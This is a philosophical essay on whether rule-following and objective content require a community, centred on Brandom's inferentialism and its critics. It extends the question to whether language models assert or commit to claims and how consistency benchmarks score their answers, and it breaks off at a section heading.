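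The usual test case is therefore a person isolated from birth, and Kusch discusses three such cases. In Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker's, a castaway decorates his walls by repeatedly copying a master pattern of a dash and three dots. When he notices a group of four dots, he looks annoyed, rubs one out and checks the marks nearby. Baker and Hacker think these corrections show both that he is following a rule and what he counts as following it.

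In another case, which several authors credit to Michael Dummett, a Rubik's cube washes up on the beach and the castaway learns to solve it. Blackburn stresses that the castaway can solve it on demand, so his success isn't chance, and that he may need diagrams he has made for himself. Kripke would say that when we describe this man as following rules, we take him into our community. Blackburn answers that we also use our own concepts when we say there is a tree on an uninhabited island, yet the tree would be there without us.

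The third castaway, Robinson junior, comes from Grant Gillett. He marks his pots of dried fruit with a berry juice that turns red when he heats it. Then a change in his brain stops him seeing red properly. He thinks he has used up all his dried fruit, but finds that he hasn't. By bleeding an animal and looking at the blood, he can discover that how he sorts things by colour has changed. Gillett concludes that Robinson can find on his own a difference between what seems right and what is right.

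The critics describe the castaways' behaviour differently. Meredith Williams suggests that the four dots may have been correct all along, and that what looks like annoyance could be rebellion against the old pattern. Norman Lillegard asks where a man isolated from birth would get the idea that the cube has a *solution*. A certain arrangement of colours might please him without being correct. Kusch compares him to ants, which find their way back to food by leaving scent marks but have no notion of doing so correctly.

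Robinson's pots are the hardest of the three cases to explain away. A decorator can change his pattern whenever he likes, but Robinson can't change whether a pot contains fruit by changing his mind about the rule. A critic can still say that Robinson has only failed to get what he wanted. That describes him well enough when he goes hungry beside a full pot, but less well if he then uses the blood to find out whether the fault lies in the pots or in himself, as Ann used the sheet of paper to test the lamp.

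### Regularities and rules

Brandom would ask whether any of this is more than complicated regular behaviour. A regularity is a pattern in what something does, whereas a rule sets out what someone ought to do and still applies to her when she breaks it. People can also act in line with a rule without following it. Kusch's example is tourists who stand on the right on London's escalators although they can't read the signs that state the rule.

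In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom rejects two simple accounts of rules. The first, which he calls "regulism" (Huemer 2020, *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*), treats rules as explicit principles. Applying a principle correctly would then require another principle, and so on without end. The second treats rules as regularities, and it fails because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, as Ann's old sums fit both plus and quus. Brandom looks instead to how people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect.

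A lone agent can treat its own performances in this way, but perhaps that is only another regularity. A calculator that did every sum twice, and printed a new answer when the results differed, would have no more of a standard of its own than an ordinary one. Blackburn makes a similar point with two identical machines. An engineer built one to add, but a fault makes it go wrong, and another engineer designed the other to give exactly those answers. Only the second machine is working correctly, and nothing inside the machines makes the difference. (Some critics say that language models, too, merely produce regularities.)

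But two calculators wired up to correct each other would be no better. If we describe correction only as behaviour, correction by others is just another regularity. Brandom can reply that people take each other to be right or wrong, rather than merely reacting to one another. Then we should be allowed to describe Ann in the same terms. It would be unfair to describe conversations in terms of right and wrong but notebooks only as machinery, and then offer the contrast as evidence.

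McManus (1995), in *The Epistemology of Self-knowledge and the Presuppositions of Rule-following*, discusses a further objection, from H. O. Mounce, that if a solitary person's corrections are our only evidence of his mistakes, he is wrong only when he treats himself as wrong. McManus replies that we can also find errors the person never noticed. Suppose a castaway has corrected every group of four dots except one, in a dark corner where he has often made mistakes before. It makes more sense to say that he missed it than that his rule calls for four dots in that corner.

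Mounce can ask what happens if the man looks again in good light, thinks it over and still insists on four dots. In that case, McManus says, he is following a different rule or none at all, and a community can't make him fail at a rule he shows no sign of recognising. This gives a person considerable authority over which rule she follows, but she can still be wrong about the things she applies it to.

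Huemer holds that rule-following also requires people to keep adjusting their behaviour to one another's. His main example is language, which changes over time and stays shared because its speakers make these adjustments. That is plausible for language, and Kusch rightly says that nobody can follow the rules of rugby alone. But people play patience alone, so we can't infer from shared practices that following a rule always requires other people.

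### What another person would have to add

To break Blackburn's symmetry, a defender of the community view needs to identify something that other people's corrections provide and no later self could. An independent check isn't enough, because Ann can get one by going to the window. Disagreement at a single moment isn't enough either, because a stick half under water can look bent to her while it feels straight in her hand.

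Protection against drift is a more promising reason to think a thinker needs others, but it doesn't show that they give her a standard. Suppose Ann's use of "red" shifts a little every day and her memory shifts with it, so her use always seems consistent to her. Ben, whose use hasn't shifted, would notice, although a whole community can drift too. But if Ben is right that Ann has drifted, she already had a standard to drift from before he said anything.

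A kind of authority is probably the best candidate for what other people can give Ann that her later selves can't. If I promise you something, only you can release me, but I can release myself from a promise to myself whenever I like. If being bound by the meaning of "red" is like owing someone a promise, then Ann's later selves can't hold her to it, because each of them could release her. But it may be more like being answerable to the colour of the cloth, which no one can release her from. The community view needs an argument that meaning binds us in the way a promise does.

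## Whether telling "it is so" from "I claim it is so" takes a second speaker

If the colour of the swatch determines whether Ann is right, "The swatch is red" can't mean the same as "I claim that the swatch is red". Anyone who explains meaning by the rules for making assertions has trouble explaining the difference. Whenever the rules allow Ann to say "The swatch is red", they also allow her to say "I may properly claim that the swatch is red", so they seem to give both sentences the same content.

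Brandom distinguishes "it is so" from "I claim it is so" by what each rules out. For example, "The swatch is red" (the colour claim) rules out different things from "I am committed to the claim that the swatch is red" (the commitment claim).

| Further claim | Incompatible with the colour claim? | Incompatible with the commitment claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational beings never evolved. | No | Yes |
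| I do not exist. | No | Yes |
| The swatch is white. | Yes | No |
| There is no swatch here, but my optic nerve is responding just as it would to a red one. | Yes | No |

Apart from "The swatch is white", the examples are Brandom's. If rational beings had never evolved, nobody would be committed to anything, but things such as pebbles could still be red. And if the swatch is white, Ann may still be committed to its being red, as she was on Monday evening.

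Brandom gives a similar pair of sentences about the future. "I will write a book about Hegel" is incompatible with "I will die in the next ten minutes", but "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" is compatible with it, unless foreseeing something guarantees that it will happen.

Brandom uses "objective" here to mean that a content isn't about anybody's attitudes. That is narrower than saying that its correctness depends on how things are, since Ann can also be wrong about her own commitments. Hale and Wright (2010), in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, therefore warn against confusing the problem of explaining how a claim can be about something other than the speaker with the problem of explaining how a well-supported claim can be false.

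They also show how to get from a difference in content to a difference between truth and proper assertion. Suppose "The swatch is red" and "I may properly claim that the swatch is red" differ in content, so that Ann's claim can be proper when the swatch isn't red. We then introduce the word "true" by the rule that it is true that *p* if and only if *p*. In that case, it isn't true that the swatch is red, even though Ann may properly claim that it is.

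### Two inferences that fail

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom uses this kind of comparison to block two inferences, which Reinikainen sets out:

- No first-person ignorance: if *p*, then I claim that *p*.
- No first-person error: if I claim that *p*, then *p*.

If both held for every *p*, Ann would have to regard herself as knowing everything and never being wrong.

Brandom's test for entailment, which he applied to "vermilion" and "red", shows why neither the colour claim nor the commitment claim entails the other. One claim entails another only if it rules out everything the other rules out. The commitment claim rules out "Rational beings never evolved" and the colour claim doesn't, so the colour claim doesn't entail it. Nor does the commitment claim entail the colour claim, because it doesn't rule out "The swatch is white".

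To the person making the claim, "it is so" and "I claim it is so" can still seem to follow from each other. If Ann says the swatch is red, she can hardly add that she makes no claim about its colour. If she says she is committed to its being red, she can't treat its colour as an open question. According to Reinikainen, Brandom accepts that both inferences preserve commitment but denies that they preserve entitlement. Ann can be entitled to say she is committed just by remembering what she said, but she needs evidence about the swatch to be entitled to say it is red. Conversely, she might look at the swatch and have adequate reason to call it red before she has claimed anything.

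### Looking for the second speaker

To follow this argument, Ann has to make claims and be able to lose her entitlement to some of them because of others. She must be able to say both what colour things are and what she is committed to. She also has to recognise which claims conflict with a statement about colour and which conflict with a statement about her commitments. The conclusion follows from comparing the two lists.

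No step in the comparison requires Ben. "Rational beings never evolved" mentions other people only in supposing they never existed, and "I do not exist" makes the same point without mentioning them. The Hegel example involves only one author's plans.

Asking whether the swatch's colour depends on general opinion does require the idea of other people. "The swatch is red" also differs in content from "People agree that the swatch is red", because only the second is incompatible with "Rational beings never evolved". A hermit without the idea of other people couldn't compare the two claims, but he couldn't mistake a claim about colour for a claim about what people think either. Similarly, a creature with no way to represent its own commitments couldn't compare them with the colour of the cloth, but that wouldn't turn its states about the cloth into states about itself.

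Brandom answers that Ann needed a second speaker before the comparison started, because she couldn't have made a claim without other people. This follows if commitment and entitlement are social statuses, as he thinks.

This may be true, but the argument doesn't show it. Brandom says the result holds "even if" the statuses are social. He is answering the worry that statuses made by people's attitudes could only yield claims about attitudes. The comparison removes that worry, because even such statuses can give the colour claim and the commitment claim different incompatibilities. It would work equally well if the statuses weren't social.

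Brandom notes in a footnote that, because his theory starts from how people assess one another's claims, a reader might wonder how someone could take a third-person view of her own attitudes. He answers that the comparison makes this possible. On his account, Ann already knows how to assess Ben's claims, and the difference between "It is red" and "I claim it is red" lets her assess her own in the same way.

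An individualist can accept most of the footnote and still ask why Ann had to begin with Ben. If she can make the comparison alone, and it lets her view her own claims from outside, she can apply it to the notebook she kept by herself. Even Reinikainen, setting out Brandom's view, explains the difference between what someone merely took to be true and what is true by contrasting the commitments she now undertakes with those she attributes "either to others or to her past self".

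Brandom's stated position in *Making It Explicit* is that a speaker could not draw this distinction alone. Briscoe quotes a passage in which Brandom says that no pattern of moves by a single individual could give her utterances objective truth conditions. But Reinikainen notes that elsewhere Brandom is less definite about whether the relevant abilities can arise only in practices between people.

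One natural worry about letting Ann assign these statuses to herself is that if she counts as committed to a claim whenever she takes herself to be, she can never be wrong about her commitments. She can still be wrong about the swatch, though, because it may be white even when she takes herself to be committed to its being red.

If she can also decide which claims are incompatible, though, she can fill in the table however she likes. So Brandom's best argument for needing a second speaker is that nothing settles which of a lone thinker's claims are incompatible. The proof can't support this argument, because it takes the incompatibilities as given. He has to rely instead on his argument from recognition, or on the doubts about whether anyone can follow a rule alone.

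### Whether incompatibility already assumes content

Hale and Wright think Brandom isn't entitled to take the incompatibilities as given. He wants to explain the content of claims by describing permitted and forbidden moves in a game, so he can't use the content of two claims to explain why they conflict.

Brandom defines two claims as incompatible when commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. Hale and Wright point out that commitment almost never literally precludes entitlement in this way, because someone can be committed to a claim by sheer prejudice while her evidence entitles her to its negation. If the swatch looks white to Ann by the window but she stubbornly insists it is red, she still has excellent reason to believe it is white. Brandom must mean that she loses her entitlement under the rules of giving and asking for reasons, whatever evidence she has.

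But suppose the rules only list which combinations of commitment and entitlement are allowed. Take "The swatch is red" and "I may properly claim that the swatch is red". It seems that whenever Ann is entitled to either, she is entitled to both. Now add "No one knows anything about the colour of the swatch". This conflicts with Ann's being in a position to claim that the swatch is red, but not with its being red. To capture the conflict, the rules must remove Ann's entitlement to "I may properly claim that the swatch is red" if she is committed to "No one knows". Since the two entitlements always go together, she also loses her entitlement to "The swatch is red". The rules then wrongly make "No one knows" incompatible with the swatch's being red.

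Brandom could deny that anyone entitled to one claim is always entitled to the other. Hale and Wright reply that this difference in entitlement would already distinguish the two claims, so he wouldn't need commitments to tell them apart.

The sentence "Rational beings never evolved" raises a similar difficulty. Nobody who makes a claim could have adequate reason to think it is true. If we only ask which combinations can occur, the sentence is incompatible with every claim anyone makes, including the colour claim. To get the answer Brandom wants, Ann has to suppose that there are no thinkers and ask whether something could still be red. She can do this without a partner, but she has to understand what "red" means.

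Brandom gives a partial answer in a note that credits Wright with an earlier version of the objection. He assesses entitlement in two stages. A scorekeeper first lists the claims Ann has some reason to make, then strikes out any that are incompatible with her other commitments. The scorekeeper can list both "The swatch is red" and "I may properly claim that the swatch is red" at the first stage, then strike out only one of them at the second. This meets the dilemma as Hale and Wright state it, because which entitlements survive now depends partly on Ann's commitments. But the scorekeeper must know to strike out one claim and keep the other, and it is hard to see how she could know this without already understanding them.

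Brandom can say that nothing needs to guide her, because understanding the claims just is being able to strike out the right ones. Hale and Wright have an example that makes this difficult to accept. "A grey raven is nesting in the Cairngorm Mountains" conflicts with "All ravens are black". It doesn't conflict with "We have evidence that all ravens are black and no significant evidence against it", since the grey raven may be nesting where nobody has looked. Yet if we became entitled to the claim about the grey raven, we would have significant evidence against the generalisation. So a rational person would strike out both of the other claims, and she would be right to, but for different reasons. The grey raven itself conflicts with "All ravens are black", whereas only our having evidence of it conflicts with the claim about our evidence. A record of what people strike out doesn't distinguish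 the two reasons.

This is a strong objection to building content out of moves in a game. It doesn't favour either side on whether the moves need two players, because everything Hale and Wright say about the ravens applies to both a solitary birdwatcher and a birdwatching club.

Hale and Wright would rather begin with truth, which they suggest explaining as superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if it is possible to have a warrant for it that would survive any further scrutiny and any improvement in our information. On Monday, Ann has a warrant for "The swatch is red", but it doesn't survive her trip to the window. The trip doesn't undermine "I may properly claim on Monday that the swatch is red", so the two claims are not equivalent.

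In unpublished notes that Hale and Wright quote, Brandom doubts that anyone can say what counts as an improvement in our information. If improvements can include new false beliefs, some false belief could upset any warrant. For instance, somebody might convince Ann that the window is tinted. If improvements can't include false beliefs, the definition relies on the notion of truth. Hale and Wright answer that we can require new beliefs to be warranted without requiring them to be true, and that warranted but misleading beliefs will upset a warrant less often as our information improves. They add that they are trying to explain how truth differs from warrant, which they can do without defining truth.

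The swatch that burned before anyone saw it in daylight is a harder case. If the fire destroyed every trace of its colour, we could never get information that warrants "It was white". Anyone who identifies truth with superassertibility must then deny that "It was white" is true. Whether or not superassertibility is a good account of truth, it doesn't require a second speaker, because carrying the swatch to the window improves Ann's information as much as hearing from Ben does.

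### Three grades of objectivity

Suppose Brandom's proof works. Reinikainen argues that it still establishes less than Brandom set out to explain. He distinguishes three grades of objectivity for the norms of a community:

- A norm is *attitude-immanent* if the whole community can't be mistaken about how to apply it. The rule for greeting people in a village is an example.
- It is *attitude-transcendent* if everyone in the community could be mistaken.
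- It is *properly objective* if the world of objects at least partly determines how to apply it correctly.

Blocking the two inferences shows that correctness isn't the same as anybody's attitude, which makes the norms for "red" attitude-transcendent. It doesn't show that correctness depends on the swatch. If a hidden lottery decided, for each thing, whether it is correct to call it "red", and nobody ever saw the results, everyone could be wrong about the swatch, but its colour would play no part in making them wrong. Reinikainen mentions a Cartesian demon instead of a lottery, and adds that there might be no correct answer at all.

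Brandom calls passing the test a "fairly weak" achievement, but he also claims that it secures a kind of correctness that depends on how things are. Early in *Making It Explicit*, he says that the objects a claim is about must be able to make it mistaken. Reinikainen is right that Brandom needs a further argument to show that passing the test secures this kind of correctness.

He considers several attempts to supply one. Bernd Prien appeals to the duty to repair incompatible commitments. Suppose someone believes that anything sour turns litmus paper red, and then tastes something sour that turns it blue. She has to change her mind about what follows from what, even if her whole community shared her original belief. Prien thinks this duty makes sense only if the world settles what follows from what. Reinikainen replies that people could have a duty to repair incompatible commitments even if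 the world didn't determine which commitments were incompatible.

Adding a second speaker doesn't close the gap, if there is one, between "everyone could be wrong" and "the cloth makes them wrong". Ronald Loeffler once proposed that speakers must also repair conflicts between their own commitments and other people's. Reinikainen asks whether two people with such a duty would still be two subjects, since Brandom identifies a subject partly by its duty to repair its own conflicts. Either way, the duty would leave open what makes their commitments conflict. Ann and Ben could argue until they agreed, and the hidden lottery could still determine whether they were right.

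### A world with conceptual structure

Brandom's later work offers a way to close the gap with a view he calls conceptual realism. On this view, the world itself has a conceptual structure, whether or not anyone thinks about it. For Brandom, having a conceptual structure means standing in relations of incompatibility and consequence, and facts stand in these relations just as claims do.

A cloth can't be red all over and white all over at the same time. A person can be committed to its being both, but ought not to be. As Reinikainen explains the view, these are two forms of one relation, incompatibility. It is impossible for an object to have incompatible properties, and impermissible for a subject to hold incompatible commitments. A fact is what someone claims when she makes a true claim, so the fact that a piece of litmus paper turned blue can conflict with her belief that it would turn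 red, and can give her a reason to change her mind as well as cause her to do so.

Brandom doesn't use the term "conceptual realism" in *Making It Explicit*, but Reinikainen finds the idea in the book. In *Facts norms and normative facts*, a reply to Habermas, Brandom likewise says people are answerable to facts whose conceptual structure doesn't, in general, come from human practice. He admits there that people can reasonably dispute whether his theory delivers "enough objectivity", for example for the concepts of mature natural sciences.

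According to Reinikainen, Brandom therefore has to add a claim about what objects are like to his starting materials. *Making It Explicit* was supposed to explain objective content by starting from people's attitudes towards one another's performances, and it gives no independent argument for the added claim. Reinikainen compares this with a mistake Brandom finds in early analytic philosophers, whose theory of meaning forced them to believe in negative and conditional facts. Brandom called these philosophers "admirable more for their conceptual heroism than for their good sense". Reinikainen takes no position on whether conceptual realism is true.

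Conceptual realism also makes it harder to justify requiring a second speaker. Brandom objected that a lone judge could repair incompatible commitments but couldn't account for their incompatibility. If being red excludes being white in the cloth itself, part of that account concerns the cloth rather than people. Brandom can reply that Ann still has to get her words to express those properties, and that, as he reads Hegel, we can understand incompatibility between properties only through the practice of repairing our commitments. But Reinikainen illustrates that practice with the litmus test, and one person can taste the liquid, watch the paper turn blue and give up the belief that it would turn red without anyone else's help.

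## Whether language models can be committed to what they say

Ben asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". He objects that the capital is Canberra, and the chatbot apologises and corrects its answer. If a person had done this, we would say that she made a claim, became answerable for it and took it back. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot has done any of these things.

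Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, one function of a chatbot's answers is arguably to inform. Second, we worry about a false sentence in a chatbot's answer to a question but not in its short story, which suggests that only the answer presents something as a fact. Third, chatbots can often defend, explain and withdraw what they have said, as we expect of people who make claims. Williams and Bayne don't think this proves that chatbots assert anything, but it does distinguish chatbots from thermometers and recorded announcements.

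### Moves that only people score

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that people do all the scorekeeping in a conversation with a language model. They enforce the standards of correctness, they alone are accountable, and the model's answer counts as a reason only once somebody treats it as one. Fenoglio thinks better models wouldn't change this, because undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice whose members challenge and sanction one another, and no behaviour can show that a system occupies that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in it.

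It is unclear what makes anyone committed to what they say. If people become committed by treating one another as answerable for their claims, as Brandom thinks, then a user who holds a chatbot to its earlier answers has begun to make the chatbot committed too. Fenoglio can reply that each party must assess the other. But chatbots also object to what their users say, and we need a reason to discount those objections other than that a machine produced them.

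Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that language models only simulate assertions, because they fit patterns rather than follow rules. A child learns to speak among people who treat what she says as right or wrong and hold her to it, whereas a model learns which tokens tend to follow which. Developers do correct models in post-training, but Sambrotta thinks this only teaches them further statistical patterns. On this view, when a model answers, nobody undertakes the commitment that a real assertion would carry.

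Sambrotta describes the child's training in terms of right and wrong, and the model's in terms of statistics. But we could also describe the child's training as changes to the connections between her brain cells, and we wouldn't conclude that she had learned only about brain cells. The contrast needs some further fact about what the child acquires and the model lacks.

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looks for such a fact in an actual exchange. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that AI companions can provide "genuine comfort" and that a ban would be disproportionate. Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies show that these companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude acknowledged a tension with its earlier claims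 and said a ban would be easier to defend if the data showed severe and widespread harm, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that Claude described a revision without fully making one.

This is a useful kind of test, but the result is weak evidence. The studies Muhammad cited were only hypothetical, so a careful person might also have answered conditionally. Muhammad replies that the hedging lets the model describe defeat without accepting it. But the studies don't strictly contradict the claim about comfort, since drinking can both comfort and harm people. One exchange also can't show how often the model would respond this way. Muhammad grants that many people would do no better, but says that others can later hold a person to her words, whereas Claude's answers form a single record mostly because a reader puts them together.

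### Whether the answers mean anything

If a chatbot's answer means nothing, it can't commit anyone to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that everything language models produce is meaningless. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false. If so, what "bat" means here depends at least partly on her intentions and not just on how others interpret it. They extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages.

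These intentions needn't be conscious plans. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it is enough that the first explains why she said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing comparable, because they encode "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind the text is about. When we find meaning in the models' answers, we are pretending that a competent speaker produced them, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like an English sentence.

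Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about "bat" is true only of the first step in the processing. Millière and Buckner explain that a model starts with one list of numbers for each token, then repeatedly adjusts it based on the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" can therefore differ between "The cave was home to a bat" and "He swung the bat". So a model could have two internal states where Sita has two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still ask what makes either state about bats, but the same question applies to the states of Sita's brain.

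Researchers can also test whether such a state explains a model's output. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to detect a feature in the network's internal activity, then alter that activity to see whether the output changes to match. In one study, erasing information about whether words were singular or plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. A similar result for the two kinds of bat would suggest that the model has something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an implicit intention, though it wouldn't show that the state concerned animals rather than patterns of words.

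Other philosophers deny that a model needs these intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a student who knows the mathematician Peano only from one false sentence on a website can still make claims about him, because she got his name from people who use it for him. They argue that a model can too, for the same reason. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the student must also intend to use the name as those people do, since she would no longer be talking about the mathematician if she gave the name to her pet aardvark.

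In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) start from Brandom's account of content, which explains meaning by the norms of inference rather than by mental states. They therefore think we can apply it to language models without deciding whether the models have intentions or minds. They also think it suits systems that process language without referring to anything outside language.

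But Brandom's account concerns what speakers ought to accept, not just which sentences tend to go together. Millière and Buckner say it is unclear whether the correlations a model learns have this normative force or only imitate it. Arai and Tsugawa look for the norms partly in post-training, and they propose a consensus theory of truth for language models. Brandom would reject this theory. If consensus just means agreement among the people who rank a model's answers, and all of them saw the swatch under the red lamp, then "The swatch is red" would be true for the model, and its claims would have content that isn't objective.

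### Part of the way in

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn accept that some models produce outputs whose function is to describe things, but argue that assertion also requires a speaker to be open to sanctions. As Williams and Bayne explain the requirement, others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and post-training may make models sensitive to people's assessments, but Butlin and Viebahn doubt that anything is bad for a current chatbot. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism but still doesn't seem to assert anything.

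Being open to sanction, such as a loss of credibility, is a plausible requirement for assertion, which is directed at other people, but a less plausible one for judgement. A hermit has no credibility to lose, but if Ann's notebook could contain mistakes without a second reader, so could the hermit's. A model that can't be sanctioned might therefore still represent things correctly or incorrectly.

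Williams and Bayne place chatbots in an intermediate category, proto-assertion. They argue that the way children develop the ability to assert shows that we need this category. Sambrotta objects that this credits models with a partial grasp of the norms of inference, when they respond only to norms about which tokens go together. This objection depends on Sambrotta's account of training. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale also takes a middle position, and Belshaw quotes his description of it in the title *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*.

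Sambrotta cites Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) in connection with the proposal that a system could understand concepts without feeling anything. If so, a model's lack of feeling wouldn't by itself rule out its having commitments. It would still be hard to say what could be bad for such a system, unless it could care about something without being conscious, which Butlin and Viebahn seem to allow.

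Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that whether models "really" speak depends on one's theory of meaning. They do if it is enough that others can use, challenge and correct what a model produces, but not if meaning requires a speaker who intends her audience to recognise her intentions. Leighton recommends asking in what sense models take part, and distinguishes two abilities. A system is sensitive to norms if it adjusts when someone points out a mistake, as Ben's chatbot did. It is responsible to norms only if it recognises its claims as its own and as binding on it. Leighton thinks current models have the first ability but entirely lack the second.

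That last verdict also depends on a theory of responsibility. In Leighton's view, speakers are responsible for what they say only if they are aware of themselves as speakers. Brandom's scorekeepers hold people to commitments that those people have never noticed, so a Brandomian needs a different reason not to hold the model responsible.

### Who would have made the claim

Suppose Ann asks the chatbot the same question in a separate conversation while it is apologising to Ben, and it answers "Sydney". The next morning Ben asks again in a new conversation and also gets "Sydney". Whether anyone has gone back on the apology depends on who made the original claim.

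| Who made the claim | What the apology did | What the later "Sydney" answers are |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | It changed nothing in the weights, so it withdrew the claim in one place only. | The same speaker contradicting itself, in Ann's case at the same moment. |
| One conversation | It withdrew the claim completely. | New claims by speakers who never made the apology. |
| The assistant character | It withdrew the claim for a character who is also talking to other people. | The character going back on what it told Ben. |
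| The developer | It withdrew the claim only if the company lets the chatbot speak for it. | The company repeating a mistake that a customer has pointed out. |

Brandom's test for a single subject is that it ought not to hold incompatible commitments. The network is a poor candidate because it can write speeches for both sides of a debate in the same hour, and nobody thinks it ought to reconcile them.

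A single conversation is a better candidate for the speaker that is committed to the answers. When the chatbot corrects an earlier answer, that answer is still in the context, and anyone reading the exchange would expect the two to fit together. Muhammad likewise treats Claude's answers as coming from one speaker. But if the speaker exists only while the conversation lasts, Ben can't hold it to those answers the next day.

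Most users probably have the assistant character in mind. It has a name and a recognisable manner, and we would expect it to tell Ann what it has just told Ben. But if the character is only what many conversations have in common, there may be nothing that can notice when two of them conflict. A product that saves Ben's correction and adds it to later contexts would help. Leighton replies that retrieval isn't enough, because the system would also have to treat the old statement as its own, let it constrain what it says next, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict.

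The developer seems a more promising candidate than the model for being committed to what the model says, because a company can keep records, publish corrections and pay damages. Nickel, whose view Williams and Bayne discuss, compares talking machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. She says the words, but the request is his. Williams and Bayne object that chatbots usually have no one in the father's role. For example, nobody at the company considered whether Sydney was the capital of Australia before the chatbot said it was.

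Being responsible for an answer's effects is also different from having made the claim. Leighton holds developers responsible for how they train a model, the companies that deploy it for where they use it, and users for relying on it. Leighton can be right about all of this even if none of them claimed that Sydney is the capital. Similarly, a firm that sells faulty thermometers may owe its customers compensation, even though it never told them their kitchens were at 19 degrees.

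Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as someone's proxies leaves a gap, because a speaker's responsibility is owed to a particular person. He thinks it seems best to assign this responsibility to the chatbot itself. If so, either chatbots don't speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe from which people can still learn, much as they learn from measuring devices. On that view, we don't need to find anyone who made the claim.

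### Tests of commitment

Part of this dispute is about what models do, and experiments can settle that part. Brandom's description of commitment suggests three tests:

1. Does the model withdraw a claim when someone shows that it is incompatible with something else the model accepts? It should say that the claim was wrong, not just that a reasonable person might reconsider it. It should also keep the claim when the user merely insists, since otherwise it may only be giving way.
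2. Does it accept the consequences? Once the chatbot has given up "Sydney", it should send a tourist who wants to see the national parliament to Canberra, and take back any earlier advice that relied on the mistake.
3. Does it carry the correction forward? An experimenter could ask again after a change of subject, in a new conversation, and in a new conversation to which the product has added saved notes.

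Each test needs a comparison group of conversations in which nobody raised the objection. If a model answers "Canberra" nine times out of ten in those conversations, giving the same answer the morning after Ben corrected it doesn't show that it kept his correction.

The experimenter also has to decide in advance whose commitments the third test concerns. Answering "Sydney" in a new conversation fails the test if the speaker is the assistant character, but is only a new mistake if each conversation counts as a separate speaker. Leighton expects current models to fail across conversations, since a user can start a new one and get an equally fluent argument for the opposite conclusion. But Leighton offers this as a familiar illustration and doesn't count how often it happens.

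If a model passes all three tests, Arai and Tsugawa could accept this as enough for commitment, because they don't ask what kind of mind is behind an inference. Griffin, who thinks a dog's practical grasp of inference may be enough for it to have a belief about a rabbit, would have little reason to ask more of a model. Briscoe would ask for more, because he thinks only a creature that already has beliefs and intentions can be committed to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would also want evidence of intentions, which would have to come from inside the network.

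To decide whether a language model is committed to what it says, Butlin and Viebahn would ask what it stands to lose, and Leighton would ask whether it recognises a claim it has withdrawn as its own. Brandom's argument from recognition also requires people to treat the model as answerable and the model to hold them to their words. We could test the model's part by checking whether it objects when a user contradicts herself. Whether people treat the model as answerable depends on them, so no improvement in the model would guarantee it.

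Sambrotta denies that any behaviour is enough to establish that a model is committed to what it says. The behaviour might still be necessary, so failing tests for it could count against the model. Fenoglio's criterion, by contrast, doesn't depend on capability at all, so neither a perfect score nor a long record of failures would be evidence for or against Fenoglio's view.

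## Whether language models keep their claims the same across contexts

Ann's notebook records her commitments only because on Tuesday she still answers for what she wrote on Monday. If a chatbot keeps track of its commitments as she does, its answer to a question shouldn't change when someone rewords the question, talks to it about another subject for an hour, or asks it to play a pirate, since none of this changes the facts. Researchers test whether a model's answers change in these ways mainly to find out how far people can rely on language models. The results also bear on whether a model can do what Briscoe thinks is enough for objectivity.

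Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state of a model should roughly meet before we call it a belief. It should be accurate on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to. It should be coherent, meaning it respects logic and stays the same when we reword a sentence. It should work the same way across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. And the model should use it to produce its text. They don't think coherence is enough, because a state that marked what most Westerners believe could be as coherent as one that marked what is true. So a model could give perfectly stable answers that depend on what people believe.

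### Scoring consistency

Suppose a model answers a list of yes-or-no questions in two wordings and gets 90 per cent right in each. If its mistakes in the two wordings are independent, it will be right both times on 81 per cent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9) and wrong both times on 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). It will therefore give the same answer to both wordings 82 per cent of the time by chance, so 91 per cent agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect consistency.

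| Where the mistakes fall | Right in each wording | Same answer in both |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question twice | 90% | 80% |
| Independently | 90% | 82% |
| Always on the same questions | 90% | 100% |
| On every question | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows how a model can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. Real models show milder versions of this. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions in six wordings, and the models that rarely changed their answers often had low accuracy. Some consistency scores also don't distinguish repeating one wrong answer from giving several different ones. *RoParQ* (2025) measures how much a model's accuracy varies across three wordings of a question, so a model that gives three different wrong answers counts as perfectly consistent because its accuracy is zero each time.

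### Rewording and negation

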